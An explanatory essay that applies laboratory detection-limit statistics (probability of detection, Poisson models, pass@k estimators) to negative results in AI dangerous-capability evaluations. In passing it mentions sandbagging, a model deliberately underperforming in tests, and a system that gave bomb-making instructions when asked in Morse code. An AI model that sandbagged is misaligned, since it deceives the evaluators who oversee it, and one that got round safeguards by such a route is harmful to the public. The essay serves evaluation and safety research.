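# Elicitation effort and detection limits in AI capability evaluations

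## How laboratories measure detection, and what AI evaluators mean by elicitation

A detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance or organism that a laboratory test finds reliably. Food laboratories, for example, test corn products for gluten and milk for bacteria, and many of their tests give only a yes or a no. A sample that gets a "no" may still contain an amount too small for the test to detect, so laboratories work out the test's detection limit.

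AI capability evaluations can also end in a "no". An evaluator sets an AI model tasks to learn whether it can do something of concern, such as breaking into a computer network, and the model fails. It may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator did too little to help it succeed. Evaluators call the work of helping it succeed elicitation. They could qualify a negative result as laboratories do, by stating how strong a capability the evaluation would have found with the elicitation it used. No published AI evaluation appears to report a limit of this kind. The statistics and much of the evidence on elicitation exist separately, and the proposal to combine them still needs testing.

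### The probability of detection

The analyte is what a laboratory test is meant to detect. AOAC International (2016), a body that sets standards for analytical methods, describes the performance of a yes-or-no test by a single quantity, the probability of detection (POD). This is the probability of a positive result at a given concentration of the analyte. POD generally rises with concentration, and validating a method means finding out how it rises. AOAC International also treats a test as yes-or-no if the instrument produces a number but the laboratory uses a cutoff to convert it to "present" or "absent" and reports only that. An AI evaluation that compares a benchmark score with a threshold has the same form.

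Real detection curves can be very steep. ISO's technical specification *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) includes a study of a gluten test for corn products, in which eighteen laboratories each ran ten tests at each of four concentrations. Of the 180 tests at each concentration, 2 were positive at 0.88 mg of gluten per kg, 177 at 2.42 mg/kg, and 178 and 180 at the two higher concentrations. Nearly all of the rise in the detection rate therefore happens between 0.88 and 2.42 mg/kg, but the study had no samples in that range, so the data can't locate the rise more exactly. ISO recommends at least two concentrations at which 20% to 80% of tests are positive, and this study had none. The gap hardly mattered here because the study only had to show that the test could detect gluten below a threshold of 20 mg/kg.

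Four older terms can be defined from the curve. A blank is a sample that the laboratory knows does not contain the analyte. The false-positive rate is the probability that a blank gives a positive result, which is the curve's height at zero concentration, POD(0). Specificity is 1 − POD(0). At any concentration c above zero, sensitivity is POD(c), and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is 1 − POD(c).

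AOAC International nevertheless calls all four terms obsolete. Earlier validation models defined them in various ways, usually without tying them to a concentration. In the gluten data, the test's "sensitivity" rose from about 1% at the lowest concentration to 100% at the highest. A single figure would therefore depend as much on the choice of samples as on the test, and a manufacturer could get any figure in that range by choosing the samples.

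A laboratory that wants one number can instead read a concentration off the curve. ISO defines the level of detection (LOD) as the concentration at and above which the POD is at least a chosen value. At LOD50 the test gives a positive result half the time, and at LOD95 95% of the time. Chemists often use the same initials for "limit of detection", the lowest quantity they can distinguish from a blank with stated confidence. LOD95 involves no comparison with a blank, so a broken test that came out positive on every sample would have an LOD95 of zero. The figure is therefore worth little unless POD(0) is reported with it.

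The POD is also a theoretical probability, which a laboratory can only estimate from the proportion of positives in a finite series of tests. According to AOAC International's table of sample sizes, a laboratory needs 60 positives in 60 independent tests to claim, with 95% confidence, that the POD at a given concentration is at least 95%. If one test is negative, it needs 89 positives in 90 tests.

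### The simplest curve

For bacteria in a liquid, the shape of the curve follows from two assumptions. Uhlig and Gowik (2017), in *Efficient estimation of the limit of detection*, start from the fact that a technician tests a small portion and not the whole sample. Let x be the mean number of organisms per portion. If the organisms fall into portions at random, the actual number k in any one portion follows a Poisson distribution:

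P(k) = x^k · exp(−x) / k!

The chance of an empty portion is P(0) = exp(−x). A perfect method, which detects every organism, misses only when the portion is empty, so its POD is 1 − exp(−x).

Real methods miss organisms that are there. Let a be the chance that the method detects any one organism, and suppose that it detects or misses each one independently. A portion with k organisms then gives a negative result with probability (1 − a)^k. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

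Σ P(k) · (1 − a)^k = exp(−x) · exp((1 − a)·x) = exp(−a·x)

and therefore

POD = 1 − exp(−a·x).

Setting the POD to 0.5 and solving for x gives LOD50 = ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a. Setting it to 0.95 gives LOD95 = −ln 0.05 / a, or about 3/a.

Uhlig and Gowik apply the model to a study in which five laboratories tested blanks and samples with 0.8 and 10 colony-forming units per millilitre, a measure of the living cells able to grow into a colony. They estimate a at 0.61, which gives an LOD50 of about 1.1 organisms and an LOD95 of about 4.9 for one-millilitre portions. A laboratory that tests one portion and finds nothing can therefore say that a sample averaging five organisms per portion would probably have given a positive result, but it can say much less about a sample averaging one.

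Even a perfect method has an LOD95 of 3, because when portions contain three organisms on average, 5% of them contain none by chance. Larger portions would reduce that share, but a better instrument would not. If *a* falls to one half, LOD95 doubles to 6.

The formula is neat, and its upper end is optimistic. With a = 0.61 it predicts a positive result 99.8% of the time at 10 organisms per millilitre, but the five laboratories got 38 positives in 40 tests, or 95%. Differences between laboratories and working conditions, which Uhlig and Gowik model separately, can produce misses like these. The formula also forces the curve to start at exactly zero and to approach 1. For chemical tests ISO uses a more flexible curve, which for an average laboratory is

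POD = H + (L − H) / (1 + (x/C)^B)

where L is the lowest probability of detection, H the highest, C the position of the climb and B its steepness. If H is below 0.95, no concentration reaches 95% detection and LOD95 does not exist. That would be an unusual finding for a well-made gluten test. It is a live possibility for an AI evaluation, where more of the same kind of effort may never bring out some capabilities.

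### What evaluators do to a model

Elicitation is work on a finished model to bring out what it can do. UK AISI, a government institute, lists the main techniques it uses in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and pick the best. They also build scaffolds, which are software that runs the model in a loop so that it can act, look at the outcome and try again. Sometimes they have several copies of the model criticise one another. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds fine-tuning, a further round of training on the finished model.

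UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Two teams testing the same model with different scaffolds may therefore in effect be testing models of different strength. UK AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that its methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

A failure under light elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because theTASK may have failed for what METR's guidelines call a "spurious" reason rather than a "real" one. A spurious failure is unrelated to underlying ability and has an easy fix that works in nearly all cases. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused (tokens are the units of text that a model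 reads and writes). A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR tells evaluators to fix every spurious failure and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. Real failures that remain after a genuine attempt at improvement count as failures.

A lightly elicited evaluation does not include this sorting, so a score of zero may be due entirely to truncated prompts and refusals. The sorting is also uncertain. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as it expected.

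A model can appear unable to do something until someone tries an unusual prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a behavior discovered only after the system's release. Testing in plain English would have missed this, no matter how often it was repeated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

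Suppose a light procedure is at 5% on the POD curve for a certain capability, meaning that it reveals the capability in 5% of evaluations of models that have it. Suppose also that neither this procedure nor a heavier one ever reveals the capability in models that lack it. Under the light procedure, a capable model fails 95% of the time and an incapable one always fails, so a failure barely distinguishes the two. If the heavier procedure has a 95% chance of revealing the capability, a capable model fails only 5% of the time, and a failure is 20 times as probable from an incapable model as from a capable one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reaches a matching result for safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A clean record in these tests is good evidence of safety if an unsafe model would often have produced harmful output, but almost no evidence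 if it would rarely have done so.

### What evaluators want a negative result to rule out

Developers base decisions on negative results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which calls for deeper testing, including prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, if preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The assessment gives the developer half marks on this point because the policy doesn't show that the elicitation would match the efforts of potential misusers. Europe's code of practice for AI developers similarly requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

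The demand makes sense because users can keep trying to get more out of a model after the evaluator has stopped. METR points out that someone may steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and fine-tune them, and that many users will try many approaches on a widely available model. METR adds that an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve is hard to set. A companion report on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (METR, 2024) describes METR's attempt to estimate how much capability modest further work would add, so that evaluators could leave a safety margin for it.

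Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in use. The essay then sets out the conditions for that bound to hold. If the danger is a human misuser, the evaluator's team must be at least as capable as the misuser, which can be judged by comparing their labour and skill. If the danger lies in the model, the evaluator must show that it isn't sandbagging (deliberately doing worse in tests than it could), or that training has removed the habit. Both arguments also assume that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. That seems right, and it is a reason to want a measured probability of detection instead of a bound that rests on argument.

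Current AI evaluation practice does not include a miss rate. METR instead asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better. These declarations are useful because they come from people who know the model. The Singapore Consensus stated in 2025 that tests were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

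The nearest precedent for a measured probability of detection comes from a different kind of AI testing, in which people choose between the outputs of two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) repeatedly draws n judgments from a dataset, with replacement, and records how often a statistical test detects that one model is better. The resulting "detectability curve" plots the probability of detection against the evaluation budget, n. The budget needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the models, so a margin half as large takes four times as many judgments.

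The resemblance to a POD curve is close, but extra judgments only make the estimate of a fixed preference more precise, while extra elicitation can change what the model does. A new tool or a round of fine-tuning may turn consistent failure into consistent success, and sampling theory cannot predict the shape of the curve of performance against elicitation effort.

A laboratory can give a detection limit for a negative result because concentration has a unit and the laboratory can test its method on samples of known concentration. An AI evaluator can at least record an elicitation budget, the amount of each kind of elicitation used in the evaluation. If the evaluator finds nothing, can they truthfully say that the same procedure, at the same budget, would have found a capability of at least a given strength 95% of the time?

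## Deciding what plays the part of concentration

When a laboratory tests milk for bacteria, their concentration is a property of the milk, but the laboratory chooses how much milk to test and how many times to repeat the test. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, the model has a capability of some strength, and the evaluator chooses how much effort to put into eliciting it. Either strength or effort could go on the horizontal axis of a detection curve. The two curves would look similar, but one would show how the chance of detection changes with the capability's strength, and the other how it changes with effort.

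Biologists who search for rare species face both questions. They often look for environmental DNA, which organisms leave in water, soil or air. The US Geological Survey's guide *eDNA Best Practices* recommends a pilot study to find out how many samples it takes to detect a population of a given size, and how small a population a given amount of effort can detect.

### The case for each axis

Effort is the convenient choice because evaluators can count attempts and tokens, and by varying the effort they can get a whole curve from one model, which is often all they have to test. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* similarly plots detectability against the number of judgments. Effort also has a large influence on results. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version on some agentic tasks. An evaluator who never varies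 the effort can't see whether performance was still rising when the evaluation stopped.

Laboratories hold their method fixed and test samples with different concentrations, so strength is the choice that matches their practice. An evaluator would hold the elicitation budget fixed, apply the same procedure to models whose capabilities ranged from absent to strong, and record how often the procedure detected the capability in each. This takes more work because the evaluator needs several models and must already know how capable each one is. But the resulting curve describes the procedure, which the evaluator can then use on an untested model.

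### How attempts trade against success rates

In the simplest case the choice of axis makes no difference to the shape of the curve. Suppose that a model completes a task with probability p in each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. This p is the per-attempt success rate, and it will serve here as the measure of strength. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of seeing at least one success is

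POD = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Then (1 − p)^k = exp(k · ln(1 − p)) ≈ exp(−pk), and

POD ≈ 1 − exp(−pk).

The curve for bacteria in a liquid was 1 − exp(−a·x), where x was the mean number of organisms in a test portion and a was the chance of detecting any one of them. That mean is the concentration c multiplied by the portion's volume v, so the curve is also 1 − exp(−a·c·v). In an AI evaluation, the success rate p replaces concentration and the number of attempts k replaces volume. The curve depends only on the product pk, so doubling the attempts has the same effect as doubling the success rate.

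The exact formula gives the following detection probabilities for some invented success rates:

| Per-attempt success rate | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Increasing either the effort or the success rate tenfold raises the probability of detection from 26% to 95%. The approximation is poor for high success rates (for p = 50% and two attempts, it gives 63% instead of the true 75%), but a few attempts are enough to detect a capability that strong anyway.

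Detection reaches 95% when pk is about 3, just as a perfect laboratory method needs an average of three organisms per portion. *Quantification of Nonproteolytic Clostridium botulinum Spore Loads in Food Materials* likewise treats the detection limit as a number of spores per test, then uses the sample volume to convert it into a concentration. *Calculating the Limit of Detection for a Dilution Series*, by Sharp, Parker and Hamilton, shows that with n independent samples the limit falls to about 3/n organisms per plated volume, or about 1 with three samples.

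### What repeated testing cannot separate

*Validation of qualitative microbiological test methods* (IJzerman-Boon and van den Heuvel, 2015) uses the same algebra to prove that yes-or-no results can give an estimate of the product of the detection proportion (the a in the formula) and the density of bacteria in the sample, but not of either one separately.

According to IJzerman-Boon (2018), in *Validation of Rapid Microbiological Methods*, if a fraction f of the samples is positive, the best estimate of a·x is −ln(1 − f). Four positives in six tests therefore give an estimate of 1.1. The data don't show how to divide that figure between a and x. For example, a method that detects every organism (a = 1) in samples averaging two organisms (x = 2) gives positive results 86% of the time, and so does a method that detects half the organisms (a = 0.5) in samples averaging four (x = 4).

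IJzerman-Boon and van den Heuvel showed that diluting the samples to get results at more concentrations doesn't solve the problem, however many dilutions the laboratory uses. For example, a tenfold dilution divides x by ten in both cases, and both methods then give 18% positives.

Microbiologists can avoid the problem by assumption. FDA's *BAM Appendix 2* explains how to estimate bacterial numbers from tubes that either show growth or don't. It assumes that a tube with even one living organism always shows growth, which amounts to setting a = 1.

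In an AI evaluation, let a be the elicitation efficiency, the share of a model's true per-attempt success rate that a procedure brings out. The true rate here is the one that the model would reach with ideal elicitation. The evaluator observes successes at the rate a·p, and for small rates

POD ≈ 1 − exp(−a·p·k).

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts. Its true rate may be 1%, or it may be 20% with a procedure that elicits only a twentieth of it. More attempts would make the 1% estimate more precise, but they can't distinguish these cases, because the number of attempts, k, is a known multiplier, like a dilution. An evaluator who reports the observed rate as the model's capability assumes that the procedure elicits all of it (a = 1). That is a poor default, because better prompts and tools often produce large gains.

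*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that the observed rate of harmful output also depends on the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Statistical models of AI capability have the same difficulty. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, considers how a question's wording affects scores. Unless we assume that average performance across natural variations in wording reflects capability, the effects of wording may be impossible to separate from the model's ability or the question's difficulty, however much data is collected.

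*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts success from the margin between an agent's capabilities and a task's demands, plus a constant. If each agent has its own constant, raising all of an agent's capabilities by the same amount and lowering its constant to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. In synthetic experiments, making all agents share one constant raised the correlation between true and estimated overall capability from 0.12 to 0.98. However, the resulting estimates are relative to the group. Adding or removing agents may shift the reference point, so the levels aren't comparable between separately fitted groups.

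Laboratories have a more direct solution called spiking, in which they add a known quantity of the organism to a sample. *Optimal Spiking Experiment for Noninferiority of Qualitative Microbiological Methods on Accuracy* (2022) shows that if the experimenter knows at least approximately the average number of organisms per sample, the detection proportion can be calculated from the share of positives. For AI, the equivalent would be a model whose capability the evaluator knows in advance.

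A laboratory can still compare two methods without samples of known contamination. The unknown density is the same for both methods, so it cancels in the ratio of the two products. In *Determination of the Relative Level of Detection*, Margaritescu and Wilrich (2013) accept that nobody can estimate a detection limit without such samples, and instead estimate the ratio between one method's limit and that of a reference method. They demonstrate this with tests for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* in fish and eggs. An AI evaluator can do the same with two elicitation procedures. If one procedure succeeds in 2% of attempts and another in 6%, the second is three times as efficient on that model, though both may bring out only a small part of what the model can do.

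Even this comparison goes wrong if the evaluator compares the probabilities of detection directly. IJzerman-Boon simulated two methods with detection proportions of 0.64 and 0.8, so the worse method was 80% as good as the better one. With an average of three organisms per sample, the expected shares of positives are 85% and 91%, which are much closer together. In 99.9% of the simulations, a standard test wrongly concluded that the worse method was more than 80% as good. A test based on the ratio of the products made this error 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Two elicitation procedures will likewise look equally good if the evaluator gives each so many attempts that both nearly always succeed.

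### Two numbers from one formula

An evaluator can solve 1 − (1 − p)^k = 0.95 for either p, the success rate per attempt, or k, the number of attempts. If p is 1%, a 95% chance of detection takes at least 299 attempts. That number applies only to a model with a 1% success rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs 2,995.

With k fixed at 300, the solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the detection limit for a budget of 300 attempts. If a model's success rate is 1% or higher, 300 attempts will include a success at least 95% of the time.

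The numbers are close, but the findings are different, and the difference matters when the evaluator doesn't know a new model's success rate. To work out how many attempts are enough, the evaluator would need to know that rate, which is what the evaluation is meant to discover. If the model lacks the capability, no number of attempts gives a 95% chance of detecting it. The evaluator does know how many attempts the budget allows. After 300 failures, they can say that a success rate of 1% or more would probably have produced at least one success, and that a rate of 0.1% probably would not have, since its chance of doing so in the table is 26%. A decision-maker can compare the 1% limit with the rate at which the capability would become dangerous.

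The effort for 95% detection is still useful for planning. If a developer decides that a success rate of 1% would be dangerous, the formula gives a minimum budget of 299 attempts. But that calculation starts from a strength chosen for safety reasons and doesn't require a curve from any particular model.

Elicitation efficiency affects both numbers. With 300 attempts, the limit on the true success rate is about 1% divided by a. The limit is 2% if the procedure brings out half the true rate, and 10% if it brings out a tenth. The 1% figure by itself is a limit on what this procedure can make the model do. To turn it into a limit on capability, the evaluator needs a value of a from models with known capabilities, and some reason to think it holds for the model under test.

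Environmental DNA laboratories already report detection limits for a stated number of analyses per sample. In *Reporting the limits of detection and quantification for environmental DNA assays*, Klymus, Merkes and colleagues (2019) define an "effective LOD" as the concentration that a laboratory will detect with 95% probability when it analyses a sample n times. The n analyses have a 95% chance of giving at least one positive if each has a chance of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 31% for eight analyses. The laboratory fits a detection curve to samples of known concentration and finds the concentration at which a single analysis has a 31% chance of a positive.

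On the simple Poisson curve, eight analyses would lower the detection limit eightfold. Klymus and colleagues examined 36 assays from seven laboratories and found an average reduction of 11.1-fold. The reduction was less than threefold for six assays and 41-fold for one. Some of this spread may come from the curve-fitting, since the choice of mathematical function alone changed the estimated limit almost ninefold in the most sensitive case. An AI evaluator should therefore expect to measure how the limit falls as the budget grows, instead of assuming that it falls in proportion.

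Evaluators must also report the budget beside the result. *Learning Something From Nothing*, an article on microbial tests that find nothing, explains that estimating a concentration from presence-or-absence results requires knowing the size of each portion tested. Similarly, a result of no successes can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

### Simulated curves with capability on the axis

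Some theoretical work on AI evaluation already puts capability on the horizontal axis. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on a single scale and suppose that evaluators have tests at every point along it. A test always fails if it targets a danger above the model's true level, and no test gives a false positive. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, an evaluator detects that a model at level y has passed a threshold y* with probability

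1 − exp(−r · (y − y*)).

The probability of detection again depends only on a product, here sensitivity multiplied by the distance past the threshold, so tests that are four times as sensitive give the same probability at a quarter of the distance.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their weaker set of tests misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time. If its sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, that rises to 40%. The numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it difficult to derive a value of r from real evaluations.

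Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, uses METR's measurements of how AI performance declines as tasks get longer to draw a separate detection curve for each testing budget. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Bova projects models from 2025 to 2030, assuming that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks lengthen, and every simulated model has the same slope, although the slopes in the data vary considerably. A task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run.

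A full evaluation in this simulation covers tasks that the model completes between 10% and 90% of the time. An evaluator with a smaller budget leaves out the hardest tasks first. Bova compares two ways of estimating capability from the results. The first fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, reads the time horizon from it, and counts the capability as detected when the estimate reaches 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. The second is modeled on ordinary benchmark scoring. It adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and counts the capability as detected when the score reaches the equivalent of the same time horizon.

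The detection rate rises steeply at the threshold even on a tight budget with the logistic estimate, but only on nearly the full budget with the weighted score. Smaller budgets shift the curve to the right, so models are well past the threshold before the evaluation detects them, and the evaluation is more likely to detect none of them by 2030.

The comparison favours the logistic estimate because the simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve it fits. It can therefore extrapolate from cheap tasks to expensive ones, which would be riskier with a real model whose abilities were uneven. The budget in Bova's simulation also pays for harder tasks, and the simulation does not represent the amount of elicitation on each task. Bova leaves the effect of research time on elicitation bias to further work. Still, the graphs have the form a detection limit requires, with capability on the axis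 and one curve per budget.

### Where the exchange breaks down

More effort is equivalent to more strength only if the repetitions are independent. This condition can fail when bacteria clump, because one sample may contain many organisms and the next none. Sharp and colleagues adjust their detection limit for this variation between samples. With one sample and an invented standard deviation equal to the mean, the limit rises from 3 organisms per plated volume to 19. Plating twice as much of that sample would halve the detectable concentration, but adding a second independent sample would divide it by about 5.5. In the Poisson model, the two would have the same effect. Unequal task difficulty causes a similar problem in AI evaluations, since a hundred more attempts at a task the model has almost no chance of solving add almost nothing.

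Fine-tuning causes a deeper problem because it changes the model under test. Food laboratories do something comparable when they let bacteria multiply before looking for them, a step called enrichment. *Application of MinION sequencing as a tool for the rapid detection* describes a method for finding *Listeria* in smoked salmon that includes 24 hours of enrichment and a further overnight period before DNA sequencing. If a single cell divided every hour, it would have about 17 million descendants after the first day. Another day at that rate would multiply the number by 17 million again, whereas testing twice as much salmon would only double it. Hours of enrichment therefore can't be traded against concentration in the same way that volume can.

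Laboratories deal with this by counting enrichment as part of the method. The researchers spiked salmon with decreasing concentrations of *Listeria* and estimated the detection limit from how often the test succeeded at each one. An evaluator could likewise include a fixed amount of fine-tuning in the elicitation budget and express the detection limit in terms of the original model's capability. The comparison fails when the original model lacks the capability entirely. Bacteria cannot grow in a sample that contains none, so a clean blank stays clean after enrichment, but training can create a capability that the model did not have before. A positive result after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a capability that the fine-tuning created. The evaluator has to decide whether the question is about what the model can do as it stands or what it could do after a stated amount of training. If a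 thief might steal the model's weights and fine-tune them, the question should include the thief's likely training budget.

Prompting has no natural unit. Ten prompts aren't ten times as much elicitation as one, since nine of them may be near-copies and the tenth may unlock the capability. To calculate how many ordinary attempts a good campaign is worth, evaluators need information they rarely have. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an invented example in which a campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign elicits nothing, that result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark where an unsafe model produces harm once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often. That number depends on the success rates assumed for the campaign.

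This is a reason not to use effort as a general axis. An evaluator can plot attempts or tokens, but can't measure a new prompt, a better tool and a round of fine-tuning on the same scale. An evaluator who uses capability as the axis doesn't need to. They do have to record the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts exactly enough to repeat them, treat prompts as separate factors where their effects matter, and apply the whole procedure to models of different strengths.

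## Estimating the curve over attempts and tokens

Attempts and tokens are the easiest kinds of elicitation for evaluators to count, and the analogy with laboratory testing is closest for attempts. But the two are separate variables. An evaluator who has 300 million tokens for a task can run 300 attempts of 1 million tokens each, or 6 attempts of 50 million. Each new attempt starts from scratch and may happen to take a better route, while a longer attempt lets the model build on its earlier work, which it has to do in tasks with many steps.

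Let L be the maximum length of an attempt in tokens, and p(L) the model's per-attempt success rate at that length. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p(L))^k. An evaluator can calculate the effect of raising k from this formula, but has to measure the effect of raising L, because longer attempts change p(L).

In this invented example, the model can't finish the task at all within 1 million tokens:

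| Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 million | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 10 million | 10% | 96% |
| 6 | 50 million | 30% | 88% |

Every row costs 300 million tokens, so an evaluator who reports only the total leaves out what matters most.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made this comparison with recorded runs of six models. At the same total budget, they set one long attempt against ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, the ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. (The FrontierMath sample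 had only 12 problems, so small differences there mean little.)

Long attempts eventually lose their advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports tests of four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions kept improving with more tokens, but more slowly, and at the largest budgets long attempts no longer improved faster than independent attempts. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on the task, the model and the size of the budget, and evaluators need to vary both k and L to find it.

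### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Coverage, or pass@k, is the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts per task. An evaluator could estimate pass@10 by running the model ten times on each task and calculating the share of tasks solved at least once. If the evaluator already has 100 attempts per task, this method wastes data because it ignores 90 of them.

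The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for computer-written code, uses all the data. Suppose that c of n attempts at a task succeed. Now imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate for the task is the share of draws with at least one success:

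pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The evaluator then averages over tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. In any set of k independent attempts, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the formula is an average over all such sets, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

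Treating c/n as the true success rate p and calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this method gives a pass@5 of 67%, while the unbiased estimator gives 78%. The bias arises because the probability that all k attempts fail drops steeply as p rises from zero and then levels off, so underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

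*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of this estimator. It is undefined when k is greater than n, because 20 attempts can't be drawn from 10. At k = n it is very coarse, because a task scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Each task's estimates at all values of k also come from a single count of successes, so the points on a smooth pass@k curve are not separate pieces of evidence, even though they may look like many measurements that agree.

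### From tasks solved to capability detected

Coverage is a share of tasks, while a detection curve shows the probability of a positive result. To estimate that probability from coverage, the evaluator must decide beforehand which results count as "capability detected".

The choice of rule can matter more than the data. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks and the model has a 10% chance of solving each one within the budget, so coverage is 10%. The probability of detection is 88% if the rule requires one solved task, but less than 1 in 100,000 if it requires ten. Even under a fixed rule, coverage doesn't determine the probability of detection. A model that always solves the same two tasks and never solves the other 18 also has 10% coverage, but the evaluator always detects its capability under the one-task rule.

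McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times and concluded that the model could do it only if at least two attempts succeeded, to exclude lucky one-off successes. Evaluators could use the same rule for single tasks, but it makes capabilities harder to detect. With five attempts, requiring one success gives a 95% chance of detection when the per-attempt success rate is about 45%, while requiring two gives the same chance only when the rate is about 66%.

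In return, the stricter rule reduces false positives, which become more likely as attempts accumulate. A language model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and McFadyen and colleagues checked its grading against two stronger models. The grader accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, or about 0.05%. If such errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is 0.5% in ten attempts, 4.9% in a hundred and 39% in a thousand. An evaluator who made a thousand attempts could therefore often "detect" a capability in a model that lacked it. Requiring two successes would lower the chance of a false detection in a thousand attempts to 9%.

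The protection is weaker if the grader keeps accepting the same wrong answer. In this check, 3 of the 20 sampled questions accounted for 96% of the errors, though nearly all the errors were correct answers that the grader had rejected. The grader rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, which would lower a model's observed success rate by about an eighth.

The rule for counting success should also fit the danger being assessed. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a small Llama model solved 88% of 500 mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. An evaluator with an answer key can find a single correct answer among 256, and so can a hacker who only has to see whether an attack worked. Someone who can't check the answers would be closer to the 45%, so a rule based on a single success overstates how useful the model is to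 them.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Under the simplest rule for a suite of tasks, the evaluator picks one task at random, and the result is positive if the model solves it at least once in k attempts. The probability of detection then equals coverage, so the pass@k curve is a detection curve.

The coverage curve usually differs from the one the independent-attempt formula gives for a single success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a suite with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001. The average success rate is 0.0505. If every task had that rate, coverage would reach 95% at 58 attempts. Actual coverage at that point is about 53%, because the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks but only about 6% of the hard ones. Coverage reaches 95% only after about 2,300 attempts, about 40 times as many.

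Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, unequal difficulty can only lower coverage when k is greater than 1. An evaluator who puts an average success rate into the simple formula will therefore overstate how much the evaluation would have found.

This doesn't hold for every detection rule. Suppose the evaluator repeatedly attempts one easy and one hard task from the same suite, and a success on either counts. A 95% chance of detection then takes 29 attempts at each, the same number calculated from the average rate. But nearly all the successes come from the easy task, so this tests for the easier capability.

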